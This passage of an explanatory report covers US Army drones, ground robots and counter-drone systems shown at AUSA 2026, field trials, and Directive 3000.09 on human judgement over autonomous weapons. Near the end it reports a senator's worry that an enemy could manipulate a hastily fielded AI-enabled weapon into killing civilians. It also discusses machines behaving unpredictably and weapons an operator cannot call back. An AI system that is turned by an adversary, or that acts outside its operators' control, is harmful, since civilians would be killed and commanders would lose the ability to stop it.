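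The Marketplace is meant for secure publication, so "open" does not mean public, and companies had to submit security documents as well as technical ones. Secrecy was never very good protection, because an enemy can capture a drone and work out its interface. Having each machine check who is sending a command and whether that sender is allowed to matters more. Bowman, who is enthusiastic about the project, says the next generation of systems should include security designed for "shared, controlled access". He calls the Fort Carson work a first bridge and "not the end state".

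In May the 4th Infantry Division tested Next Generation Command and Control, an earlier open-interface project, under cyber and electronic attacks modelled on real threats, according to the U.S. Army. The exercise tested the command software across a whole division but did not include the 74 products from Fort Carson, each of which gives an attacker another possible way into the network.

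## Which drones and robots did companies show at AUSA 2026?

Small drones were the most common hardware in the exhibition hall, followed, perhaps, by robots that look like trucks with everything above the wheels removed. Cazalet (2026), in *AUSA 2026*, writes that people at the show called these robots "skateboards". Most have four driven wheels and a flat deck with rails for securing cargo or a weapon. Thomas (2026), in *AUSA 2026*, saw less heavy armour and more light vehicles and first-person-view attack drones, which a pilot steers into the target using video from the drone's camera.

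The table covers nine of the exhibits. The ranges, weights and speeds are the makers' claims. "No order reported" means only that reporters at the show mentioned none.

| Type | System and maker | Makers' figures | What it does without a person aboard or in control | Stage in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground robot | Humvee-based robot, AM General | Room for four pallets | Carries cargo, drones or weapons | Demonstration vehicle; the Army chose AM General for Project Sustainment |
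| Ground robot | Razorback, Hypercraft, with Forterra's driving software | 300 horsepower; 800 km range; 38 kilowatts of electricity | Drives itself | First public showing; no order reported |
| Ground robot | Muskox, American Rheinmetall | – | Carries supplies | Competing in Project Sustainment |
| Ground robot | Silverado robot, GM Defense | – | Drives with nobody aboard | On display; no order reported |
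| Ground robot | Two uncrewed trucks, Oshkosh | – | Drive with nobody aboard | On display; no order reported |
| One-way attack drone | Tyr, Heaviside | 2.5 kg; over 40 km; over 240 km/h; over an hour in the air | Finds its own way | Newly unveiled; no Army order reported |
| Drone launcher for crewed vehicles | PERCH 2.0, General Dynamics, firing AeroVironment's Switchblade 300 | Fits the Abrams tank and the Stryker | Little: the vehicle's crew directs the drone | Army has ordered prototypes for a trial |
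| Drone launcher for uncrewed vehicles | Nest, XTEND, with Scorpio 1000 drones | – | Launches drones with no crew beside it | Newly shown on AM General's robot |
| Network | Radio network, Persistent Systems | Linked 14 of 25 companies' products in one exercise | Passes data between machines | Army units already use it |

### Robots made from ordinary trucks

AM General makes the Humvee, which the Army has driven since the 1980s. The company's robot uses the Humvee's chassis, with a deck in place of the cab. Shatiel Edwards, AM General's chief growth officer, told Cazalet that the idea was to use "something that the army already has in their inventory". Army mechanics know the chassis, and depots stock the parts. AM General is also looking at converting old Humvees into robots. That could be cheaper still, but a worn-out truck is more likely to break down, and there would be no driver to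 notice early signs of a fault.

GM Defense also showed an uncrewed version of the Silverado pickup, and Oshkosh brought its two uncrewed trucks, according to Shephard's *AUSA 2026*. Cost is a large part of these vehicles' appeal. The Army cancelled the tracked Robotic Combat Vehicle in 2025, partly because of its price. Cazalet suspects that cost also influenced the Army's later preference for wheels, since tracked vehicles usually cost more to buy and maintain.

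The drawback of a converted truck is its size. A Humvee is nearly five metres long, and removing the cab reduces its height but not its length. Many of the ground robots in Ukraine are much smaller, so they are easier to hide and cheaper to replace.

The deck of AM General's robot has room for four pallets, each 1.2 metres by 1 metre. The robot could carry four pallets of something light, but probably only one or two of water or ammunition. A pallet of bottled water stacked a metre high weighs around a tonne, and four would weigh about four tonnes, well beyond what a Humvee normally carries.

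The vehicle debuted in March at a smaller AUSA event in Alabama, as Carpenter (2026) announced in *AM General is Driving Innovation at AUSA Global Force 2026*. There it had a cargo crane, and a small robot called FireAnt rode on the deck. In April the company showed it at a Marine Corps exhibition, armed with a 30 mm cannon, Stinger anti-aircraft missiles and guided rockets to shoot down drones. In June it went to Eurosatory, a large arms fair in Paris, as Adamowski (2026) reported in *Humvee maker AM General to pitch unmanned ground vehicle at Eurosatory*. In October the company added the XTEND launcher, which turns the truck into a carrier for small drones.

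AM General took one vehicle to four shows with three different loads, which is a sensible way to look for a customer and suggests that the company doesn't yet know which use will attract buyers. Shephard's reporter concluded that industry believes in a market for large ground robots "despite the limited number of concrete opportunities". The main opportunity in the US Army is Project Sustainment, which is still at the prototype stage. Adamowski reports that Ukraine's military, by contrast, aimed to contract for 25,000 ground robots in the first half of 2026, more than double its total for all of 2025.

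### How a robot truck finds its way

Hypercraft builds the Razorback vehicle, and Forterra supplies its driving software, AutoDrive, which runs on more than 200 vehicles in active service (Ceder, 2026, *Forterra partners with Hypercraft on autonomous vehicle for high-risk missions*). That makes AutoDrive one of the more mature products in the table, although its pairing with Hypercraft's vehicle was new.

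Off-road driving software generally lets a soldier mark a destination on a digital map, often with a few points to pass through and areas to avoid. The order is short enough to send over a weak radio link, and the vehicle can usually continue if the link then fails.

The vehicle gets its position from satellite signals. When an enemy jams those, it has to estimate its position from how far its wheels have rolled and from motion sensors that register turns and bumps. Small errors add up, so the estimate gets worse the farther the vehicle travels. Some systems correct it by comparing landmarks with a stored map.

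The vehicle scans the ground ahead with cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Its software divides that ground into small patches and estimates whether the vehicle can cross each one. It then plots a path through the passable patches and steers the vehicle along it, repeating the process many times a second.

Judging the ground is the hard part. Tall grass can look as solid as a wall on lidar, and a ditch may not show up until the vehicle is nearly in it. A puddle might be five centimetres deep or a metre. If the software is set too cautiously, the truck stops at every bush and a soldier has to take over, but if it isn't set cautiously enough, a truck carrying ammunition can end up in a ditch.

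Hypercraft also advertises 38 kilowatts of electrical power for the vehicle's payload, roughly the average use of thirty American homes. A supply robot needs very little of this but a radar, jammer or laser weapon needs a lot, which suggests that the makers intend the vehicle to do more than carry supplies. Scott Sanders of Forterra told Ceder that the Razorback could carry many kinds of weapon "without modification". Its range of 500 miles (800 kilometres) is far more than a robot needs to carry supplies the last few kilometres to the infantry, but would help on long roads between depots. Ceder's article gives the payload as "4,0000 volumes", which may be a garbled 4,000 pounds (1,800 kilograms), but this is a guess.

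### A five-pound weapon for use against tanks

Heaviside Industries (2026) presented the Tyr, a fixed-wing loitering munition, as a "five-pound tank-killer". Soldiers detach its wings to carry it and reattach them before launch. With the rest of its equipment, the system weighs about 15 pounds (7 kilograms). The Norwegian arms maker Nammo supplies a choice of four warheads.

The Javelin, the anti-tank missile that American infantry fire from the shoulder, weighs around 22 kilograms ready to fire and has a range of a few kilometres. If Heaviside's figures are right, a soldier with a Tyr could carry a third of the weight and attack a tank ten times further away, from behind a hill.

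The makers' figures for the Tyr probably don't all apply to the same flight. At its claimed top speed of 240 kilometres an hour, the drone would cover its claimed range of 40 kilometres in ten minutes. It presumably flies much more slowly to stay up for an hour, and uses the high speed only for the final attack. The reach of its radio, rather than its battery, may also limit its range. The headline figures don't include how long the Tyr can search after flying 40 kilometres, which a buyer would want to know.

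The other doubt is whether the warhead is powerful enough to destroy a tank. A Javelin's warhead weighs about 8 kilograms, three times as much as the whole Tyr. A small explosive charge can still destroy a tank if it hits the thin armour on the roof or over the engine, and small drones in Ukraine have done this many times. But many tanks now have cages or netting over those places. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of Breaking Defense's coverage of the show, mentions that Nammo also provides a range for live firing, but the published accounts of the launch give no results from live firing.

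Heaviside is a young company with about 70 employees and one announced government contract, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Heaviside's $600M bet on a five-pound loitering munition* (2026), from an investment site. Investors still valued the firm at $600 million in August, two months before it showed the weapon. They are betting on very large orders for cheap munitions, but Heaviside has many rivals for those orders. Shephard describes a market that has boomed over the past five years and that new makers are still entering.

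### Launching drones from a tank

PERCH 2.0 is a box of drone launch tubes that mounts on the outside of an armoured vehicle. On an Abrams tank, it replaces a storage box on the side of the turret, near the loader's position. It uses the vehicle's existing attachment points, so mechanics don't have to weld or cut anything, according to Militarnyi's *PERCH 2.0 System for Launching Kamikaze Drones from Abrams Tanks* (2026).

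A tank's gun fires more or less straight, so its crew normally has to see a target to hit it, and the target can then see the tank. With PERCH, the crew can stay behind a ridge and launch a Switchblade 300. The drone leaves its tube, opens its wings and sends back video, which a crew member uses to find a target and direct the drone into it.

AeroVironment's newer and larger Switchblade 400 has a stabilised day camera, an infrared camera and, according to Army Recognition, onboard software for "aided target recognition", which picks out likely targets for the operator to consider. The company gives its identification range as 5.5 kilometres by day and 1.4 kilometres at night. If the drone flew straight towards a target at 150 kilometres an hour, the operator would have a little over two minutes to decide in daylight and about 34 seconds in the dark. The drone can circle to gain time, but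 this uses up its battery and gives the enemy longer to notice it. The soldier who launches it can also pass control to someone further forward, which extends the distance at which the drone stays in contact.

As part of the Army's trial of PERCH, soldiers in the 1st Brigade of the 1st Cavalry Division, at Fort Hood, are to judge whether they can install, use and reload the launcher without neglecting their main jobs. An Abrams has a crew of four, and all of them are busy in a fight. Reloading looks awkward because the launcher is outside the armour and someone may have to climb out to reach it.

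The Army ordered three prototypes in August through an existing contract for technical support of the Abrams. General Dynamics planned to deliver four by the end of October. Neither Militarnyi nor *Media Monitor* explains the extra one. The Army had not announced a decision to equip its tanks with PERCH in quantity.

The new version may also do less than the old one. At the 2025 meeting, General Dynamics proposed a launcher with three Switchblade 300s and one Switchblade 600, a heavier model for attacking armoured vehicles. Later that month, soldiers at Fort Hood launched both models from an Abrams while practising how to get through obstacles. In October 2026, the company presented only the 300. If that is the final design, a tank crew could scout ahead and attack lighter targets but would lose its best drone for hitting another tank.

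### Directing many machines at once

Software that directs a group of robots is hard to show at an exhibition, and reporters wrote much less about it than about vehicles. It has to divide a job between many machines, for example by giving each of ten drones a different part of a wood to search, and then divide the job again when two of them crash. It is easy to confuse with a network, which carries messages between machines, or with driving software such as AutoDrive, which steers one vehicle.

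Persistent Systems sells the network that connects the machines. Mike Gold, a vice president at the company, told FW-MAG's *AUSA2026* that it had been "hard to showcase the 0s and 1s of a network at a trade show". His best evidence was Scarlet Dragon, an XVIII Airborne Corps exercise where the company connected the products of 14 of the 25 participating firms. That experience is useful and close to what the Army wanted in Operation Jailbreak, but soldiers still have to tell each connected machine what to do.

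FireAnt, the small robot that AM General carried on its deck in March, comes closer. Its maker, Swarmbotics AI, designs it to work in groups. In August the Army tested a Bradley armoured infantry vehicle carrying a load of FireAnts. Trevithick (2026), in *Bradley Fighting Vehicle Lugging Load Of Swarming Ground Drones*, saw possible uses in scouting and attack.

Some of the software announced at the meeting was meant to help people rather than direct robots. General Dynamics chose Primordial to build an AI assistant for combat vehicle crews. The Army also awarded just under $100 million to nine companies for applications on Next Generation Command and Control, its new command software. The average award was about $11 million, a large sum for a small software firm and more than most of the robot makers at the meeting could report.

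### How the exhibits matched the Army's priorities

The 1 October memo listed the systems the Army wants first. The table compares that list with the exhibits reporters described. Reporters can't visit every stand, so a gap in the table does not prove that no company showed that type of system.

| Army priority | Closest exhibits | Little or nothing reported |
|---|---|---|
| Fires | Tyr; PERCH 2.0 | Uncrewed rocket launchers and howitzers |
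| Combat vehicles | Flat-decked robots that can carry weapons | Uncrewed vehicles with armour |
| Resupply by watercraft | None | Boats of any kind |
| Breaching | Forterra's driving software | Mine-clearing robots |
| Reconnaissance and targeting | Switchblade 300, which can scout as well as attack | Large, long-range drones |
| Crewed-uncrewed teaming | PERCH 2.0 | Drones that work with helicopters |

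The lack of boats is the easiest to explain, since a vessel of the size the Pentagon wants would be expensive to bring into a convention hall in central Washington. Forterra counts as a breaching company only because it is one of the Army's contractors for mine-clearing robots.

The lack of uncrewed artillery is more surprising, since every version of the Army's plans includes autonomous fires. At the 2025 meeting, Oshkosh displayed a launcher that can work without a crew. In 2026 the artillery news was mostly about crewed howitzers, such as those South Korea's Hanwha is offering the Army. The closest to an uncrewed gun was AM General's truck with the 30 mm cannon, but that was the truck's April configuration, and it is meant for air defence.

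Larger uncrewed aircraft also drew more attention in 2025 than in 2026. At the 2025 meeting, General Atomics unveiled the Gray Eagle STOL, a version of the Army's large surveillance drone that can fly from dirt fields and warships. In 2026, the latest report on high-altitude surveillance came from the Army itself and was about balloons. The Army had sent swarms of them to the Middle East to support Central Command, but according to *Media Monitor* it has not decided what to do next in this area.

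The most common ground robots on show were built largely for supply, but ground resupply is not on the memo's list. The mismatch probably arose because the memo came out only ten days before the exhibition opened, while companies design their stands months ahead. They had built for Project Sustainment, which was already under way. The October 2027 meeting will be a better test of whether companies are following the memo.

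### Equipment for stopping drones

Many companies at the show were selling protection against drones. As attack drones get cheaper, shooting them down with missiles makes less sense, so makers offered several cheaper methods. L3Harris was the furthest along. On 13 October it announced that it had delivered the Army's first units of VAMPIRE, a launcher for small guided rockets that can reach drones about six kilometres away. KBR's FIREFLY, a 10-kilowatt laser, is going to Army bases for a one-year pilot programme, with a competitive "shoot-off" in December. Epirus and General Dynamics displayed only a concept, a crewed pickup truck with a microwave weapon intended to disable the electronics of many drones at once. Other firms offered drones that chase other drones. *AUSA 2026* (Felstead, 2026) reports that Powerus claims a speed of 349 kilometres an hour for its new Guardian-3, nearly twice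 that of the Iranian-designed Shahed drones it is meant to catch. The largest sale that reporters mentioned was to Kuwait, which has signed a $494 million contract with MARSS for counter-drone equipment and support, Shephard reported.

### What a visitor can learn from a stand

Visitors to a trade show can check some things directly. Anyone allowed to pick up a Tyr can tell whether it weighs five pounds. A tank commander can look at PERCH and see what it blocks, where the crew's bags will have to go, and whether someone wearing gloves could reload it. An engineer may answer a question that the brochure leaves out. Visitors can also see which companies are working together, which matters for machines like the Razorback that combine several firms' products.

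The displays don't show whether the weapons work, because nobody can drive a robot truck through mud, jam a radio link, fly a drone for 40 kilometres or fire a warhead at a tank inside the hall. Videos help a little, but the maker chooses which runs to show, and a video of one hit doesn't show how many attempts missed. Price is just as hard to judge, because the cost of a hand-built demonstration model is a poor guide to the cost of the thousandth copy.

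An exhibit's appearance is also a poor guide to how far along the system is. General Dynamics brought a one-eighth scale model of the Wolf XM30, its candidate to replace the Bradley, but the company had delivered a full-size prototype to the Army in August, according to Oliverio (2026), in *General Dynamics showcases Wolf XM30, new counter-drone systems at AUSA*. The pickup with the microwave weapon was still a concept, although the exhibit was full-size.

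Epirus announced at the show that it had signed a cooperative research and development agreement with the Army's ground vehicle centre on 13 October to study fitting its microwave weapon to Army vehicles. Under such an agreement, the two sides share staff, facilities and results, but the government does not pay the company or promise to buy anything. Leonardo announced a counter-drone contract worth up to $500 million over three years. The contract lets Leonardo compete for individual orders, so it could in principle receive very few.

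KBR told FW-MAG that its laser "is not a prototype" and had already been proven against drones weighing up to about 600 kilograms. The Army is still trying it for a year at its own bases before making any larger decision. Soldiers there will operate the laser in rain, dust and heat, and find out how often it breaks down and whether they can fix it.

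## How much do the machines decide for themselves, and how have they done in trials?

In recent Army exercises, machines did much of the moving and searching, and soldiers generally chose what to attack. Evidence of how well the machines work has to come from field exercises like these, because an exhibition can't show it. Most of the public accounts come from people responsible for the machines, and they contain few numbers.

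### Who does what on a mission

An armed drone's mission involves several kinds of decision, and the software for some is much more advanced than for others. The table roughly divides these decisions for the equipment the Army has or is trying out.

| Task | What software can do | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Follow a route, steer around obstacles, and often keep going after the link fails | Sets the destination and the areas to avoid; rescues a stuck vehicle |
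| Search | Cover a given area in a set pattern | Chooses the area and watches much of the video |
| Target recognition | Mark objects that look like vehicles or people | Decides whether the mark is right and whether the object is hostile |
| Decision to fire | Home in on a target that someone has chosen; in some air defence systems, also choose incoming missiles | Chooses the target and authorises the attack |
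| Coordination | Pass data between machines; divide simple jobs within a small group | Assigns missions, keeps aircraft apart, and reorganises after losses |

Navigation is the most mature autonomous function. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, compared the Army's task to that of Coco, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver food in cities. If a Coco robot can get from one place to another, he said, "surely your Army can figure this out" (Federal News Network). The comparison is fair for a supply run on a good road, but a delivery robot has accurate maps and a phone network, and it doesn't face enemy attack.

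For search and recognition, the Army's autonomy office wants scouts that spot mines and ambushes, sentries that listen as well as look, and drones that map the enemy's radio emissions, according to its briefing. Each would send a report or an alert to a person. The office's team with the 4th Infantry Division is also working on "hunter-killer" operations, which pair a drone with a loitering munition. The briefing does not specify who would approve the attack.

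Recognising an object is different from deciding that it is a lawful target. Software can learn to recognise a particular tank from many angles, but it is much harder for it to determine whether the crew is trying to surrender or whether friendly troops captured the tank that morning.

Some weapons already operate partly on their own. A Javelin missile guides itself to the tank its operator picked. Patriot air defence batteries can engage incoming missiles automatically while a crew supervises. Adam Ropelewski, writing in the Modern War Institute's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026), says there is no evidence that any nation has used an AI-enabled weapon without a human in the loop. A United Nations panel suggested in 2021 that armed drones in Libya might have attacked people on their own, but it did not establish that they had.

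### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on the decision to fire is Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter issued in 2012 as deputy defense secretary. The Pentagon last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

The central rule in the Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023, the current public text) is that weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office worked on the 2023 update, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive doesn't prohibit developing any particular weapon.

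The directive covers weapons that choose their own targets and provides a procedure for approving them, but Pentagon officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than that. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, one official says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That may well describe current practice.

Whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon may search, track, recommend targets, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target, as long as an operator has selected the individual target or a "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group but a model of tank does not, so a drone sent to attack the four tanks beside a certain bridge is semi-autonomous, while one sent to attack any tank of that model in the valley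 is autonomous. People often use the terms loosely, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that the confusion can lead to dangerous oversights when units deploy the weapons.

Both kinds of weapon must complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator. The Army must test them realistically, against an enemy who adapts, and their controls must make clear which actions are the operator's and which are the machine's. The people who use them remain bound by the law of war.

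The directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles, to mines, or to munitions that an operator guides by hand.

### Which weapons need senior approval

Three senior officials generally must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The undersecretary for research joins them for the first, and the undersecretary for acquisition joins them for the second. The examples below are imaginary.

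| Machine | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Supply boat with no weapons | No | The directive does not cover it |
| Drone that homes in on a tank an operator has picked | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Drone that may attack any tank of one model in a valley | Yes | A model of tank is not a specific target group |
| Gun that automatically shoots down drones attacking a staffed base, with a soldier able to stop it | No | Supervised local defence against equipment |
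| The same gun, set to fire at approaching infantry | Yes | The exemption covers equipment, not people |

The deputy defense secretary can waive the directive's review in cases of urgent military need. The directive defines "fielding" as operational use, which excludes tests, exercises and experiments. An experimental unit of the kind FASCOM is to support could therefore train with an autonomous weapon that had not been approved for use in war, although the review before formal development might still apply.

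Software updates are a harder problem. A weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, targets, surroundings or likely countermeasures take it outside the earlier approval. Miller told The Washington Times that the Army now works in "weekly spin cycles". Most weekly changes would presumably be too small to trigger a review, but fifty of them could add up to a substantially different weapon, and someone has to notice when that happens.

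It is hard to tell how often the Pentagon has used this procedure. A spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In June 2026 the Pentagon was still saying little about particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Outsiders can't tell whether the Army has avoided autonomous weapons or has built some under exemptions.

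The directive also leaves a gap when machines are linked in a network. In the Army's plan for artillery, an unarmed robot finds a target, software passes on the target's position, and a gun fires. The robot is outside the directive because it has no weapon, and the gun is an ordinary gun. If software also took over the approval to fire, the network would choose and attack targets even though none of its parts looked like an autonomous weapon. CSIS proposes treating such a software "kill chain" as a weapon system in its own right.

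### The rewrite that was due in September

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. It may have missed the deadline or updated the directive without releasing the new text, so the 2023 version is the best public guide but may not be the latest.

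The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the order, tells the security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, but also to make sure that their systems are reliable and controllable. It says commanders will remain accountable, but the obligations in that passage concern free speech, surveillance and civil liberties, and the memorandum sets no new rule on who is responsible for a mistaken attack.

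Critics are also uneasy about the Pentagon's policy that companies must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, and about its treatment of the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon took actions against the company that the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls unprecedented and coercive.

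A Senate version of the annual defence bill would put some of the directive's testing rules into law and make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. It would also bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from the directive, but NOTUS points out that the bill does not define it. The bill would still matter because a defence secretary, who can rewrite the directive, could not rewrite a law.

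The Army's October announcements added nothing on this point. Telle's four instructions cover a command, unit design, purchasing and personnel, but not who may authorise force. The published accounts of LaNeve's announcement at AUSA and Vincent's account of the Project Agincourt memo of 30 November do not mention human control of force either. The directive still applies to the new units, because it binds every military department whether or not an order mentions it. But the Army named units for autonomous fires and armoured reconnaissance without explaining publicly what their machines may decide.

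### Drones against line charges in Louisiana

The 3rd Brigade of the 82nd Airborne Division began an exercise on 9 March 2026 at Fort Polk, Louisiana, where brigades go to fight a resident force that plays the enemy. *JRTC 26-05 Tranformation in Contact* (Clark, 2026) describes the exercise as part of a programme, running since 2024, in which ordinary units try out new technology and tactics as they train.

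Axios' *Inside the 82nd Airborne's machine-fueled fight* (2026) describes a night of the division's exercise at a reconnaissance company's command post. The company's soldiers were helping to defend the fictional city of Dara Lam. They planned to use drones to find and destroy the other side's mine-clearing line charges from a distance, before the attackers could open a lane. One man there said using the drones felt like cheating, and another called Switchblades "artillery on easy mode". A colonel told Axios the long-range reconnaissance drone was "very capable".

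These impressions have some value because they come from people who had just used the equipment, but they don't show how many drones crashed, lost their links or went after the wrong vehicle. It is also unclear how much the drones did on their own, though the scene suggests that people were controlling them.

The plan for Dara Lam exposes a problem with the breaching robots that the Army is also developing. They are meant to tow the same sort of charge, and an enemy with cheap drones would hunt for them in the same way. Removing the crew saves soldiers' lives but doesn't protect the charge, so a robotic breach still needs a defence against drones.

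### The 101st Airborne's robots

The 3rd Mobile Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division trained at the same centre in April. Its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, said in the U.S. Army's *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division continuous transformation media roundtable* that he had spent a year at Duke University researching lethal autonomous systems and AI.

Bell described his method to DefenseScoop as a "drone contact layer". Robots go ahead of the riflemen and disrupt the enemy in depth, and the riflemen then finish the fight. His brigade used many robots in a breach, apparently during the same exercise. A ground robot with a machine gun guarded one of his artillery batteries, freeing soldiers to join the attack.

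The guard robot is the clearest example in these trials of a machine saving labour, but it would be more persuasive with figures for how many soldiers it released and how many it took to operate the gun, watch the video and change the batteries. If a soldier fired the gun remotely, the robot moved the sentry to a safer place without replacing him. The Army would need senior approval to use the robot in a real war if it could choose human targets itself.

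Bell's division also tried a new strike drone, the Atlas. Soldiers were training with it at Fort Polk on 5 April, and the U.S. Army's *101st ABN DIV (AA) first to employ Aevex Atlas technology at JRTC* gives 18 April as the date of the system's first validation, in a live-fire exercise. Thirteen days is impressively quick for soldiers to learn a new weapon, but it is very little time to discover the weapon's rarer faults.

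In a separate demonstration, the division tried to have a machine always meet the enemy first. Soldiers sent a cheap drone before sending an engineer to breach an obstacle, and a Gray Eagle surveillance drone before sending someone to mark a target with a laser. The U.S. Army's *101st Airborne Division tests next-gen drones* quotes the coordinator, Chief Warrant Officer Page Frazier, as saying they had done "some unorthodox things". A visiting Army Reserve official was grateful that the division had shared "what has worked, and what hasn't". The division evidently had failures to report, and knowing what they were would help outside readers.

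### The mine-clearing run

The line-charge demonstration with Overland AI's uncrewed Ripsaw M5 was a narrower test. The task suits a robot well because the vehicle only has to reach a known place and set off a charge, without having to classify people as hostile or not.

The assessment is Miller's, taken from an AI-assisted summary of his interview with The Washington Times. He is in charge of promoting such technology in the Army. The summary doesn't include the number of attempts or mention jamming, mud or opposing fire. It shows that the machine can do the job at least once, in conditions the organisers chose.

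The 4th Infantry Division's exercise at Fort Carson in May tested command software. It did not test how well a machine selects targets.

In a better trial, the same unit would attack the same position several times, with and without the robots and with and without jamming, while outside evaluators counted losses and mistakes. The Pentagon has an office for realistic testing, though Hegseth cut its staff sharply in 2025.

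### Jamming, terrain and the number of soldiers per machine

The Army's autonomy office lists power, radio spectrum, bandwidth, cyber attack and electronic warfare as problems it still has to deal with, and these are connected. If 50 drones each send back video at two megabits a second, the network has to carry 100 megabits a second. That is a lot for radios in a forest, and a strong signal also helps the enemy find the sender. If software on each drone sends only a still picture and a position when it finds something, the load falls to almost nothing, but no person sees what the software missed.

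A machine that loses its link can stop, turn back or carry on. A supply truck that stops may block the road, and one that turns back may drive through the same jamming again, so carrying on is often best. But under the directive, a weapon that can't finish an attack as its commander intended must either break off or get an operator's input. Without a link, it can only break off.

Terrain mainly affects how often a machine needs help, and that determines how many machines one soldier can manage. If a ground robot drives for nine minutes on its own and then needs a soldier's attention for one, the soldier can in principle manage ten of them. If rough ground cuts the nine minutes to two, the same soldier can manage only three robots.

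This calculation doesn't hold under jamming, which tends to affect every robot in an area at once. All ten may stop together, and the soldier may have no link to help them. A unit staffed for an average day will then have too few people. The calculation also leaves out mechanics, guards and the second shift, so a whole unit will always need more people per robot than the ratio for one operator at a screen suggests.

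### The case for more autonomy

The most practical reason to let machines decide more is that jamming cuts operators off from them. This strongly supports autonomous navigation and homing, but is a weaker reason to let machines choose their own targets. If jamming covers only the last kilometre, the operator can pick a tank from two kilometres away and the drone can finish the attack alone. The current directive counts that as semi-autonomous and requires no senior review. The case for letting drones choose targets gets stronger the further out jamming reaches. If the link fails ten kilometres short, before anyone has seen a target, a drone that isn't allowed to choose one has to come home or crash. The case also depends on how well alternatives to radio links, such as fibre-optic cables, work.

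The other main argument for autonomy is that an army short of soldiers would like each one to direct many machines, which isn't possible if somebody has to steer each machine and study each picture.

Critics reply that steering is only part of the work, and that human approval soon becomes the slowest step. Ropelewski cites an estimate that Gospel, an Israeli AI system, recommends targets at least 50 times faster than human analysts. If the number of people checking stays the same, each recommendation gets at most a fiftieth of the attention. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not ensure real control over such decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Supporters of autonomy can also cite this time pressure, because a rushed approval adds delay but little judgement. But an army could instead have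 the software recommend fewer targets and give people longer to examine them.

### The case against

Ray Ramos led a platoon of Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to shoot, and two Rangers were wounded. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) argues that autonomous weapons may work in the open sky or at sea, but that close combat on the ground needs a human decision. A child crouching beside a road might be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. Ramos thinks software can compare the image with learned patterns but can't judge what it means.

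Ramos accepts that he was human and still got it wrong, and says that software that flagged contradictions between the reports might have changed the outcome. He is willing to let the machine help but objects to letting it make the decision. His confidence that more data and computing power cannot close the gap is harder to accept, since AI has improved at many tasks that people once thought needed human understanding. The Army would still have to show that a system can do this in combat, which none of the trials above tested.

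The share of misidentified targets also depends on how rare real targets are. Suppose an area contains 1,000 vehicles, of which ten are enemy tanks. The software detects 95 per cent of the tanks and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everything else. It will flag nine or ten tanks and about 20 other vehicles, so about two out of three flags are wrong. A machine that attacked everything it flagged would mostly hit tractors, lorries and cars.

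The same software's flags are much more reliable where there are few other vehicles. With ten tanks and ten other vehicles, about one flag in fifty is wrong. This is the best answer to the worry about misidentification, and it explains why the directive's limits on time and area matter so much. But the limits depend on someone knowing what is in the area, and civilians move. Misidentification also happens in the air. In 2003, American Patriot batteries mistook a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen.

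Human approval does not by itself prevent mistaken strikes. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data, according to NOTUS. If a person is always in the loop for critical decisions, as the Pentagon says, that person did not catch the error.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, worries that an enemy could cause such errors deliberately. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026) argued that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, which could then close its bases or airspace to American forces. The enemy would gain more from that than from destroying the weapon. He asked whether the Pentagon had assessed the risk, and NOTUS reported the following week that he had not heard back.

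A related danger is unpredictable behaviour, in which a machine does something nobody intended, whether or not an enemy caused it. The risk is greater in groups of machines because each one reacts to the others. The usual safeguards are thorough testing and a way for an operator to stop the weapon. The directive requires testers to look for unexpected behaviour, and a supervised weapon must let its operator end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

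The case for autonomy is strongest when the link to the operator has failed, as it can under jamming, but then nobody can call the weapon back. The only remaining controls are the limits its designers built in: a boundary it may not cross, a time limit, and a short list of targets. These can work reasonably well for a drone with half an hour of battery, but they are less reassuring for a ground robot that can sit in a wood for days.

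It is also unclear who would be responsible for a machine's mistake. Ramos told his commander at once that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. If a machine had chosen the target, responsibility might lie with the soldier who switched it on, the commander who sent it, the officials who approved it or the company that wrote the software, and each could plausibly blame another.

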